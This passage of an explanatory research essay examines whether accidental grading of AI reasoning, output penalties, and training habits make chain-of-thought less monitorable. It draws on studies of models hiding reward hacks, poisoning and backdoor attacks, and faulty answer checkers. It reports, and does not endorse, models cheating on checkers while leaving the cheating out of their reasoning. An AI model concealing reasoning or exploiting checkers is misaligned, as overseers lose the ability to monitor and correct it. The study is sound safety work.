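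A third method, DAPO, discards tied groups, but the effect of the 0.001 deduction depends on how a tie is defined. If a tie means identical rewards, the deduction breaks it and the group stays in. The version that Chang and colleagues used keeps only groups with both correct and incorrect answers, so it would discard the group despite the deduction.

This may weaken the case that the accidents were harmless, depending on which training method each laboratory used and how many of its affected groups were close to a tie. The linear rule is a reasonable first guess for Dr. GRPO, but under GRPO a low average strength is much weaker evidence that an accident was harmless.

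### Pressure from graders that never see the reasoning

Even if accidentally grading a model's reasoning has some effect, that effect may be small compared with everything else that shapes the reasoning. Shlegeris thinks it very plausible that spillover from grading outputs matters more than OpenAI's accident did. Leading laboratories grade outputs throughout training, so this spillover could occur in nearly every episode.

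Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, identified two ways in which it can reach the chain of thought. Let $R$ be the reward for solving the task and $P$ a penalty for something in the output. Neither depends directly on the reasoning $z$. But the policy gradient applies the total to the reasoning and the output alike:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-P)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid s) + (R-P)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s, z)\big]$$

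In the first term, the penalty acts on the reasoning itself. A model that has written a word in its reasoning is more likely to use it in its answer. If the grader penalises the word in answers, attempts that avoid it in the reasoning tend to score better, so training reinforces reasoning without the word. Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover.

The penalty in the second term changes how the model writes its output, and this change can carry over to the reasoning because the same parameters produce both, as Korbak and colleagues had warned. This effect, called parametric spillover, would occur even if the reasoning had no influence on whether the output was penalized.

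Each mechanism has a proposed remedy. "Reward targeting" removes $P$ from the first term, so that training reinforces reasoning only for solving the task. "Mind & Face" uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so that the two no longer share parameters. Mind & Face needs more computing power to generate text, but the researchers estimated when discussing their early results that it would at most double the amount.

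The researchers tried both remedies in three settings and averaged each result over ten training runs. In one setting, a model with 8 billion parameters had to solve a puzzle and submit the answer to a checking program. It could only succeed reliably by opening the program and copying the answer. When the researchers penalised outputs that mentioned doing this, the model kept submitting the right answer but mentioned the program less often in its reasoning. Using both remedies together prevented this spillover entirely, and the model still earned a high reward.

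In another setting, a 4-billion-parameter model answered questions whose correct answers were random, so it had to rely on a hint in the prompt. Penalizing the model for mentioning the hint in its output also made it mention the hint much less in its reasoning, although it kept using the hint. The remedies worked less well here, because either one alone kept the model open about the hint in its reasoning but lowered the reward, and using both reduced the reward almost to zero.

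The remaining setting was an algebra task with a penalty for writing one particular expression in the output. The expression also disappeared from the chain of thought. A reader pointed out that the model might have stopped using the method that involved the expression, and the researchers agreed that this wasn't concealment. They now present the result as a case in which grading the output greatly changed how the model reasoned.

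The relevance of this result to commercial models is disputed. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), an earlier research note from the same team, reported the effect in a 4-billion-parameter model, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied with several caveats. He said that the cheating took little or no reasoning, so the model didn't need to write about it, and that there was only one task, for which the model could learn a narrow trick. The researchers had also altered the task so that cheating was the only way to earn the reward, and had designed the penalty to produce this effect. The penalty applied to the model's explanations of its actions, which Shah considered about as close as one could get to grading the reasoning without looking at it.

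Shah also found the results not very alarming. A language model judge had scored how openly the chain of thought discussed reading the checking program. By his reading, that score fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, while the share of tasks the model passed fell from 93.8% to 82.6%. Perhaps a model that learns to hide its cheating also gets worse at its tasks, which would give developers a separate reason to avoid such training.

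Luke Marks, one of the researchers, accepted the caveats but reported that after 40,000 episodes instead of 10,000, the judge's score had fallen to 0.05 and the model was passing 87% of tasks. The loss in performance may therefore shrink with more training. Marks added that the researchers had found the effect without much searching. The penalties on single words had worked at the first attempt, and the judge's prompt had needed only a few changes.

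The later paper uses three settings, which answers Shah's point about the single task. But in two of them the model still could not succeed without the behaviour that the penalty discouraged it from mentioning, whereas ordinary training tasks usually have an honest solution as well. The models were also small. Tomek Korbak, a co-author of the 2025 paper on monitorability, expected spillover to weaken in larger models and in those with more training in reasoning. Such models may separate thinking from answering more sharply.

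Nobody has published a comparison of spillover and accidental grading in the same commercial model, so the claim that spillover matters more is still a judgement, based mostly on how much more often graders look at outputs than at reasoning. Other routine training choices may also matter. At AISI, Golechha, Black and Bloom compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model's reasoning matched its behaviour only in the run without a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model.

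### Habits inherited from earlier models

A model can also pick up reasoning habits before reinforcement learning begins. Mythos Preview was first trained to imitate transcripts from earlier Claude models, and Shlegeris notes that OpenAI sometimes trains its models in a similar way. If an earlier model learned to leave things out of its reasoning, its successor may learn to do the same. He thinks OpenAI would find it very hard to trace such effects afterward.

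A reader of Shlegeris's review suggested that imitating tidy examples could teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even if the earlier model had no problem. Without that training, the model might have written openly about misbehaving. The reader was unsure how much this matters in practice, and guessed that it may matter little if the imitation comes before the rest of training.

Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, applies this kind of argument to Anthropic in the group's post on the Claude incidents. He guesses that Anthropic's training has in effect worked against the chain of thought, and that this largely explains why Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He doesn't think the accidents were the main cause. Besides the blurred line between thinking and output, he thinks it plausible that the examples used to start off training played a part.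 Some of those examples may show a model that has clearly worked something out without writing about it, and that habit could then transfer broadly.

If Greenblatt is right, removing the error that affected 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes would have left most of the difference between the two companies' models in place. Shlegeris, reasoning similarly, believes campaigners and laboratory staff would be wrong to focus too heavily on preventing accidental grading, because the reasoning might become unmonitorable even if they succeeded.

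However, inheritance between models also weakens the case for ignoring a small accident. Suppose that grading the chain of thought in 1.5% of episodes makes a model slightly less candid, and that its developer then uses the model to write training examples for the next one. That slight reticence would appear throughout the examples, even if no grader ever saw the new model's own chain of thought.

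## The case that the number of episodes matters more than their share

A small percentage of a very large training run is still a large number of episodes. Laboratories rarely disclose the size of their runs, but suppose a leading model trains on 10 million episodes, about twice as many as in the DeepSeek run. An error that affected 1.5% of them would affect 150,000 episodes.

For scale, a small run in *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) used 51,200 episodes. It trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each prompt. The goal was to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and the model improved even in subjects that the training had not covered.

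| Accident | Share | Episodes out of an assumed 10 million | Compared with the small run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 800,000 | About 16 times as many |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 150,000 | About 3 times as many |
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | Under 0.01% | Under 1,000 | Under 2%, or about two steps |

If a run of 51,200 episodes can change a model's general behaviour, then 150,000 affected episodes might do so too, and it isn't obvious why 9.85 million clean ones would prevent it. But this comparison favours the argument. Samyani and Jozdien got much weaker results with other models, and they designed their rewards to produce the change, whereas in an accident the reasoning may hardly affect the scores. At a strength of 0.01, the linear rule would count the 150,000 episodes as 1,500, or about three steps of the small run.

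The assumed size of the run matters just as much. In his review for Redwood Research, Shlegeris guesses that the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens. At 10,000 tokens an episode, that would be a billion episodes, and 1.5% of them would be 15 million. If seeing the reasoning changed the grader's score in only 1% of those, which he thinks OpenAI's comparison of graders could have missed, the pressure would still have acted on 150,000 episodes, or 1.5 billion tokens. Shlegeris finds it plausible that this is more reinforcement learning, on a more capable base model, than in almost any study of how quickly such training damages monitorability. He would like to compare the most pressure that OpenAI's evidence allows with the least that does harm, but nobody has measured that minimum at this scale.

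OpenAI's reassurance also depends on counts. Nearly all of its deliberate experiments applied pressure to more samples than the accident did. This makes the largest guesses less likely, because it would be surprising if OpenAI had used more than 15 million episodes in each of several side experiments. The true number for GPT-5.4 Thinking is probably well below that, but it could still be far more than outside researchers can afford to test.

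### Penalties for a rare statement

Shlegeris describes a case in which even a tiny number of penalties might matter. In 0.1% of the episodes that the faulty grader scores, the model mentions in its chain of thought that it has power-seeking goals its developers did not intend. The grader lowers the score only in those episodes. The model learns not to mention the goals, but the rest of its reasoning stays the same, so a general monitorability score does not change.

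The penalty would reach 0.1% of 1.5% of all episodes, or 15 in a million (1.5 × 10⁻⁵). That is 150 episodes in the assumed run of 10 million. The review gives the share as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is the correct product for the separate case where the grader changes 1% of its scores.

A simplified calculation shows how 150 penalties could be enough. Let $p$ be the probability that the model makes the statement in any one episode, $\Delta$ the reward it loses by doing so, and $\eta$ the size of a training step. When the statement is rare, each penalty in the plain policy gradient lowers the logarithm of $p$ by about $\eta\Delta$. After $m$ penalties,

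$$p_m \approx p_0\, e^{-\eta\Delta m}$$

The share of affected episodes appears nowhere in this formula. Halving the rate takes $\ln 2/(\eta\Delta)$ penalties, however rare the statement was to begin with. Rarity only makes the process slower, because more episodes go by before the model makes the statement again. After $N$ affected episodes, the rate is

$$p \approx \frac{p_0}{1+\eta\Delta\, p_0 N}$$

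If $\eta\Delta$ is 0.01 (an invented value), 69 penalties halve the rate. Over 150,000 affected episodes, the rate falls from 0.1% to 0.04%. The grader gives about 92 penalties instead of 150 because the penalised behaviour becomes rarer during training. In a run ten times as long with the same share of affected episodes, the rate falls to about 0.006%. Another 10 million clean episodes would not change the rate.

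The answer depends heavily on the invented value of $\eta\Delta$. If it were 0.0001, 150,000 affected episodes would lower the rate by less than 2%. The calculation also assumes that the model has a single tendency to make the statement across all kinds of task, and that nothing in the clean episodes counteracts the change. But training often penalizes the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, and that penalty applies in clean episodes too. It would tend to restore the statement, so adding clean episodes would help.

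OpenAI staff told Shlegeris that they considered his scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. He accepts that they may have read enough transcripts, or had other models read enough, to notice if a model mentioned alarming goals once in a thousand episodes. He is less sure that they would notice the loss of something milder. Ruling out an effect on 1% of scores would not reassure him much either, because he thinks the possible effects vary in size by orders of magnitude, so an effect on 0.1% of scores would remain a real possibility.

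### Adding clean data while the altered data stays fixed

In most training runs, share and count rise and fall together. An experimenter can separate them by holding the number of altered examples fixed and adding clean data, which should weaken the effect only if share matters.

Computer security researchers have run this experiment many times while studying data poisoning, in which an attacker slips altered examples into a model's training data. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Earlier studies mostly described the attacker's effort as a percentage of the training data. If that percentage is what matters, large models should be safer, since an attacker would have to plant a huge amount of text to make up even 0.1% of their data.

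In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 altered documents at random through the data, meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. With repeats, the experiment took 72 training runs.

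A hundred altered documents were too few to teach the behaviour to a model of any size. With 250, every model learned it, although the documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The models also learned it at similar points in training, and after seeing the same number of altered documents they behaved much alike, however much clean text had come in between.

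Model size and the amount of clean data grew together in those runs. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset a real effect of dilution by the clean data. Souly and colleagues checked this by training the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and again got similar results. That is only a fourfold range, but their fine-tuning experiments cover a much wider one.

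Fine-tuning means further training on examples of prompts and desired responses. Here the model was always Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the altered examples taught it to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The researchers varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of altered examples again largely determined the result. An equation that they fitted to these runs gives the rate of success as

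$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of altered examples. By this equation, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 altered examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The share falls from 1.7% to 0.02%, and three more examples make up for it. Other equations would fit the same runs about as well, as the researchers point out, so nobody should extend this one to millions of examples. Within the range they tested, clean data diluted the effect very little.

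They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 altered examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

### The required number is not a constant

Other results from Souly and colleagues suggest that a number such as 250 may not apply to other kinds of training, because the number needed can depend on the learning rate. When they raised the learning rate sixteenfold for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of altered examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. Reinforcement learning often uses low learning rates. One of the reward experiments described below used a learning rate one fiftieth of that in the Llama fine-tuning, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

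The model needed to see more altered examples in total when the researchers packed many into the same batch, so that it learned from all of them in one step. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on altered data. Reinforcement learning usually groups its episodes, and the DeepSeek run put 16 attempts at one task in a single step. If the researchers are right, 150,000 affected episodes would have more effect spread over many steps than packed into a few, and the number of episodes alone would not predict the effect well.

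Timing could matter too. Redwood Research notes that the earlier error in Claude Opus 4.6 fell mostly near the end of training. In the fine-tuning experiments, when all the altered examples came first, enough clean training afterwards reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. When they all came last, a hundred or more were very effective but 20 were not, although 20 had been enough at the start. The researchers could not explain that difference. Late examples also lost most of their effect when the learning rate fell steadily over the run, because the training steps were small by then. A late error in a commercial model would not be overwritten by later training, but it might also have little effect if the developer lowers the learning rate towards the end.

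### When the training signal is a reward

Fine-tuning on an altered example shows the model the exact text to produce, but an altered reward has no effect on a behaviour the model never tries.

Early evidence suggested that this made reinforcement learning much harder to corrupt. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied the standard method at the time for making chatbots safe. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to score well with the reward model. They took about 42,500 such comparisons, added a trigger to some of the prompts, and swapped which response was marked as preferred in those examples.

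The reward model was much easier to corrupt than the chatbot. With 0.5% of the comparisons (212) altered, a reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the safer response only 43% of the time when the trigger was present, down from 73%. The chatbot's behaviour changed only when the altered share reached about 5%, or some 2,100 comparisons, for models with both 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Rando and Tramèr also reported the most direct evidence against the view that the count matters more. They trained the chatbot for two passes over a dataset with 3% altered comparisons, for a total of about 2,550 exposures to altered prompts. This produced a working backdoor, but a weaker one than a single pass at 5%, which involved only about 2,100 exposures. They concluded that the share probably matters more than the absolute number.

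This result doesn't settle whether share or count matters more, because the researchers never held the number of altered comparisons fixed while adding clean ones. The two chatbots also trained with different reward models. With the trigger present, the reward model trained on 3% altered data chose the safer response 38% of the time, against 28% for the one trained on 5%, so it probably favoured harmful responses less consistently. The second pass also reused altered prompts.

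There is nonetheless a good reason why share should matter to a reward model. Suppose that it sees many comparisons of the same kind, and that a fraction $q$ of the labels favour the wrong response. Its standard training objective is lowest when the better response scores higher by

$$r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}} = \ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

With 5% of the labels wrong, the gap is about 2.9, and doubling the number of correct labels widens it to about 3.6. Ten times as many labels in the same proportions would leave it unchanged. When labels conflict over cases the reward model cannot distinguish, it learns a kind of average, so only the share of each label matters. The method has to tolerate such conflicts because human annotators often disagree, and Rando and Tramèr suggest that this tolerance also protects it against deliberate tampering.

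### Programs that check the answer

Much reasoning-model training now uses programs to check answers instead of a reward model. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, tried to plant a backdoor during this kind of training by altering only prompts, not the checking program. They used 200 altered prompts alongside 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming tasks.

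They also trained models on the 200 altered prompts alone, which gives an unusually wide comparison of shares. A model with 3 billion parameters gave harmful responses to the trigger 12.1% of the time before training, 73.5% after training on the altered prompts alone, and 74.4% after training on those prompts mixed with the 8,000 mathematics problems. Across five models and three subjects, removing the clean data never changed the result by more than four percentage points. When the researchers varied the amount of clean data, the outcome again depended mainly on the number of altered prompts.

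The 200 altered prompts produced 8,000 episodes, because the model made eight attempts at each and went through the dataset five times. That would be 0.08% of the assumed run of 10 million episodes. The earlier error in Opus 4.6 falls below that level, and the accidents in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 Thinking are far above it. But Guo and colleagues carefully selected their prompts for their effect. A cruder selection worked much less well, and the episodes affected by an accident aren't selected at all.

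Their comparison of training methods fits the idea that rewards change behaviour less efficiently than fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on 50 altered examples had about as much effect as reinforcement learning on 200 altered prompts, and planting a backdoor through a reward model was the hardest of all. But the backdoor carried over better to unfamiliar kinds of task when it was trained with rewards, working 82% of the time, compared with at most 39% after fine-tuning. The researchers think fine-tuning taught the model particular responses, while rewards strengthened a variety of harmful behaviours that it already produced, though rarely.

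Such behaviours can be very rare at the start. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used fine-tuning to plant a behaviour that appeared in at most 0.2% of cases. The model then went through ordinary reinforcement learning, with no altered episodes or rewards. The behaviour happened to earn more reward than the model's own efforts wherever the model tried it, so its rate rose to between 40% and 98% on tasks like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on others.

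Silence about shortcuts easily meets the first condition. In Google's accident, the model left 11.2% of its hacks unmentioned before the penalty had any effect, so training had plenty of silent attempts to reinforce. Whether silence raises the reward depends on the grader, and after an accident it may do so only in the affected episodes.

### Why backdoors are an imperfect guide

An attacker makes every altered example teach the same lesson, but a grader that accidentally sees the reasoning may penalise an admission in one episode and reward its honesty in the next. If it penalised 55 candid attempts out of 100 and rewarded the other 45 equally strongly, the net effect would be that of ten penalties. Counting every episode in which the grader saw the reasoning would therefore greatly overstate the pressure against candour.

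The trigger is an even more important difference, because clean data almost never contains it and so doesn't teach the model another way to respond to it. This explains how 212 altered comparisons could corrupt a reward model that averages over conflicting labels. They were 0.5% of all the comparisons, but 100% of those with the trigger. Adding clean data lowers the first percentage but not the second. Examples that directly contradict the backdoor work much better than clean data. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 100 of them removed most of a backdoor's effect.

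A general habit has no such protection, because a model can take a shortcut in almost any programming task, and most of the episodes in which it might mention one are clean. The poisoning experiments offer some evidence that general behaviour is hard to change with so few examples. The models that learned to write gibberish after a trigger showed no visible change in their writing without it, though 250 documents had been enough to install the backdoor in one with 13 billion parameters. The fine-tuned Llama models still refused harmful requests when there was no trigger. Attackers want models to behave normally without the trigger, because that keeps the backdoor hidden.

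A small share of training can change a model's general behaviour in other circumstances. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, the OpenAI work that Samyani and Jozdien set out to reproduce, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small fraction of training in traits such as honesty to an otherwise standard run. They used no trigger, and the model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 outside tests. However, much of the other training may have encouraged the same behaviour.

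An accidental error may also come with a cue. The error in Mythos Preview's training affected office and computer-use tasks, which a model can easily tell from mathematics problems, and it may have covered nearly all of the episodes in some of those environments. The model could then learn to leave things out in that kind of work, as it would learn to respond to a trigger, and clean mathematics episodes would do little to prevent it. If a faulty grader instead scores scattered episodes in every environment, the model can't tell which ones it will score, so the clean episodes are more likely to dilute the effect.

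## The case that consistency decides

Besides diluting the effect of a faulty grader, clean episodes may reward the candour that the grader discourages. On this view, a training pressure changes the model's habits, however small its share of episodes, unless the rest of training opposes it strongly enough.

### An equation from evolutionary biology

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived a formula that adds up such pressures. It turned out to be the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait from one generation to the next.

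In the language-model version, the population is everything the model might write. Each pair of a prompt $x$ and an output $a$ gets a score $s(x,a)$, for example 1 if the chain of thought mentions a shortcut and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level $T$ is the average score, weighted by how likely each output is, so in this example it is the fraction of outputs that mention a shortcut. A training step multiplies the probability of each output by

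$$\omega_t(x,a) = \frac{\Pr_{t+1}(x,a)}{\Pr_t(x,a)}$$

Under the old probabilities, the average of $\omega_t$ is exactly 1, because the new probabilities must also add up to 1. We can therefore write the new trait level as an average over the old population, $T_{t+1} = \mathbb{E}[\omega_t s_{t+1}]$. Writing $s_{t+1}$ as $s_t + \Delta s_t$ and subtracting the old level gives

$$\Delta T_t = \mathbb{E}[\omega_t s_t] - \mathbb{E}[s_t] + \mathbb{E}[\omega_t \Delta s_t] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t) + \mathbb{E}[\omega_t \Delta s_t]$$

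The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to gain probability and negative if they tend to lose it. The other term, transmission, covers changes in an output's score when the output stays the same. Transmission is zero for any property of the text, since a transcript that mentions a shortcut does so whichever version of the model wrote it. It may be nonzero for a pattern in the model's internal activity, which training can change.

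In the invented group of four attempts, the model cheats openly in A, cheats silently in B, and fails honestly in C and D. It loses half a point in A for mentioning the trick. Suppose these are the only four things the model can write, each with a probability of 25%, and that a training step multiplies each probability by one plus a tenth of the attempt's advantage. Open cheating rises to 25.8%, silent cheating rises to 28.8%, and each honest failure falls to 22.7%. The model now mentions its trick slightly more often, but the share of its cheating that is open has dropped from 50% to 47%. A researcher could therefore conclude that the grader made the model more candid or less candid, depending on which figure they track.

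The covariance is the same whether the trait itself is rewarded or accompanies something that is. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads or shrinks by association a hitchhiker. They demonstrated the effect in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality score, not on the trait. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common if good answers tended to have it and less common if bad answers did, although the rewards were identical in every version of the simulation.

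Grading for something else could also change how often a model admits to taking shortcuts. If chains of thought with such admissions are longer than average, a small length penalty in every episode would make admissions rarer, even if no grader was asked to look for them. Reading the graders' instructions is therefore not enough to tell whether training, on balance, encourages or discourages a habit.

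The Price equation can't forecast it either. The covariance depends on the model's probabilities after the step, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened. They also suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when an undesirable trait is spreading. If the trait is in the chain of thought, the penalty would itself be reasoning pressure.

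### Where the balance tips

A toy case shows what the consistency view implies for a small accident. It is only an illustration, and it assumes that a single habit governs every episode. In a share $p$ of episodes, a faulty grader takes 0.2 off the reward when the model makes a certain statement. In all the others, making the statement raises the reward by 0.01 on average, perhaps because a written plan is slightly more likely to work. The net push on the statement is

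$$g(p) = -0.2\,p + 0.01\,(1-p)$$

For one shared tendency and a plain policy gradient with step size $\eta$, the covariance in the Price equation is about $\eta\,[T(1-T)]^2\,g(p)$. The current frequency of the statement affects how fast the habit changes, but only $g$ determines the direction. It changes sign at

$$p^* = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.2} \approx 4.8\%$$

An 8% share therefore suppresses the statement, while a 1.5% share lets it spread. These are the shares in the Anthropic and OpenAI accidents, but the penalty and the benefit are invented, and a modest change in either would put both shares on the same side of the threshold.

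| Share affected | Net push with no benefit elsewhere | With a benefit of 0.01 | With a benefit of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | −0.0030 | +0.0069 | +0.0167 |
| 4.8% | −0.0096 | About 0 | +0.0094 |
| 8% | −0.0160 | −0.0068 | +0.0024 |

If the statement brings no benefit in clean episodes, any share of flawed episodes will suppress it, though a share of 1.5% takes about five times as many training episodes as a share of 8%. The number of flawed episodes matters most in this case, because clean episodes don't repair the damage. If the statement does bring a benefit in clean episodes, adding more of them lowers the share of flawed episodes and can reverse the outcome.

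The benefit would be hard to measure. If it is one extra success per hundred attempts, and the model succeeds about half the time, a researcher would need roughly 20,000 attempts with the statement and 20,000 without it to distinguish the benefit from zero. A large training run has far more attempts than that, so the benefit could affect training even if it were too small to detect in routine tests.

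The threshold also depends on the training method. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, which can greatly enlarge a small penalty. Suppose one attempt in eight makes the statement and all eight would otherwise tie. A bonus of 0.01 then counts for as much as a penalty of 0.2, so the threshold is a 50% share. But if the benefit is one extra success in a hundred, at tasks the model solves half the time, it is worth only about 0.02 in average advantage, compared with 3.02 for the penalty in a tied group. The threshold then falls to about 0.7%, and even a 1.5% share would suppress the statement. Candour seems more likely to help by occasionally making a plan succeed than by earning a small bonus every time, so the 4.8% figure may be too high for GRPO.

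### Hints that are sometimes right

Soubki and colleagues tested how a habit develops when it raises the reward in some episodes and lowers it in others. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Except in some runs, each prompt included a suggestion from a user, such as "My guess is B." The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each run used 100 updates and 12,800 responses in total, and they ran every condition with three random seeds.

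The test for this habit used 512 questions with wrong hints. It compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer and when the hint suggested a different wrong one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no hints, changing the hint made almost no difference at the end of training. The total change the researchers calculated from the Price equation differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 in every condition.

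With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so a model that cannot do the sum gains from copying the hint only if hints are right more often than that. As this reasoning suggests, the model's copying changed somewhere between 25% and 50% hint accuracy. The model copied nearly all the hints even when only half were right, so the amount of copying wasn't proportional to the hints' accuracy. A habit that does better on average than the alternative can therefore take over completely, even if it often fails.

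When the suggested answer was right 10% of the time, the model could have raised its chance of being right from 25% to 30% by avoiding that answer and guessing among the other three. It apparently didn't learn to do this, so a small advantage may need more than 12,800 training responses to have a visible effect, even when it clearly favors one behavior.

The experiment also differs from an accident with the chain of thought in that the model could write at most 16 tokens, so the habit was in its answers rather than in written reasoning. The researchers also did not test accuracies between 25% and 50%, where the balance would have been close.

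### Random errors and one-sided errors

If consistency decides whether a model's reasoning habits change, a grader that makes many random mistakes should do less harm than one that makes fewer mistakes, all in the same direction. Research on faulty answer checkers mostly supports this.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a checker that fails some good answers and passes some bad ones at random. They use $J$ for the fraction of good answers that pass minus the fraction of bad answers that pass. Under GRPO, the probability $B$ of a bad answer then changes at the rate

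$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[B(1-B)]^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This has the same form as the toy case, with $J/\sigma$ playing the part of the net push. A checker that passes 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones has a $J$ of 0.6. Its mistakes slow learning down, but in theory the model ends up just as accurate as with a perfect checker. If $J$ is negative, the model learns to give bad answers. Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of $J$.

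The analysis assumes that the checker's mistakes are random, meaning that nothing in the text affects them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) contrasts random errors with systematic ones, which depend on a property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones. For example, a grader that takes off points for admitting a shortcut makes a systematic error, and the model can avoid it by leaving out the admission.

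Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic checking errors by training models to add and subtract decimals. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed final accuracy. Systematically accepting wrong answers did much more damage. When the checker passed any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin its responses with that word and stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the word was "python", the model began to write imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

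The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because the model learned to produce more of the responses that the checker wrongly accepted. In another comparison, a checker that erred on one side of the correct answer caused a collapse, while a checker that erred on both sides made more mistakes but only limited the model's progress. This is some of the best evidence that the direction of a checker's errors can matter more than their frequency.

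Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that rejected correct answers if they contained a common formatting mark. The model's accuracy recovered after a delay and ended close to that of a model with a perfect checker, because the model had stopped using the mark. A grader that rejects good work when the reasoning admits a shortcut makes the same kind of error. The model's performance might recover fully, but it would have stopped admitting shortcuts.

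Researchers disagree about how much harm random errors do. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a Qwen model tolerated up to 70% corrupted labels in mathematics and science but deteriorated at 50% on graph problems, as did a Llama model. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that performance fell by up to 11.4% as the share of wrong annotations grew. The models' responses also became shorter, so the errors affected the written reasoning even though they were not designed to.

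Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as random. If an answer key has a wrong entry, the same error recurs every time the model attempts that problem, and the model can learn the wrong answer. The Llama model learned corrupted labels almost as fast as correct ones. Errors in real checkers also tend to recur. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied faults already present in a set of programming tests, which let the same incorrect programs through each time. The paper also cites earlier work in which random rewards produced large gains on a mathematics test, because a bias in how GRPO limits the size of its steps can push a model in a particular direction even when the rewards don't.

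A language model that grades reasoning probably makes both random and consistent errors. Its scores may vary for no clear reason, and it may also consistently mark down certain admissions. The random errors would mostly cancel out over many episodes, but the consistent ones would add up.

### Whether the rest of training favours candour

The toy case gave candour a small benefit in clean episodes. Experiments that reward only the outcome suggest the real benefit may be positive, zero or negative, depending on the tasks. When Baker and colleagues rewarded a model only for passing programming tests, it became more explicit about its cheating. In Google's run without the exposed reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

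Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found the opposite in two of their three training environments. In one, the model solved hard mathematics problems, and a checker accepted the right answer or any negative number. In the other, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and was rewarded if the result compiled, even if it was trivial. With no penalty on the reasoning, the model learned to write plausible steps in its chain of thought and then give an answer that exploited the checker. A monitor reading the reasoning became much less accurate.

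If clean training pushes towards silence in this way, no share is safe, because the change would already be under way and a small accident would only speed it up.

Developers could try to supply the opposing pressure themselves. Anwar and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. For attempt $i$ at task $x$, with reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$, the reward is based on

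$$\hat{I}_i = \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_\theta(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the chains of thought from 16 attempts at the same task. The reward is high if the attempt's own reasoning makes the output much more likely than the reasoning from the whole group does on average. If the model reasons honestly and then exploits the checker, its reasoning gives little warning of the output and earns little. Nobody has to label which attempts were hacks.

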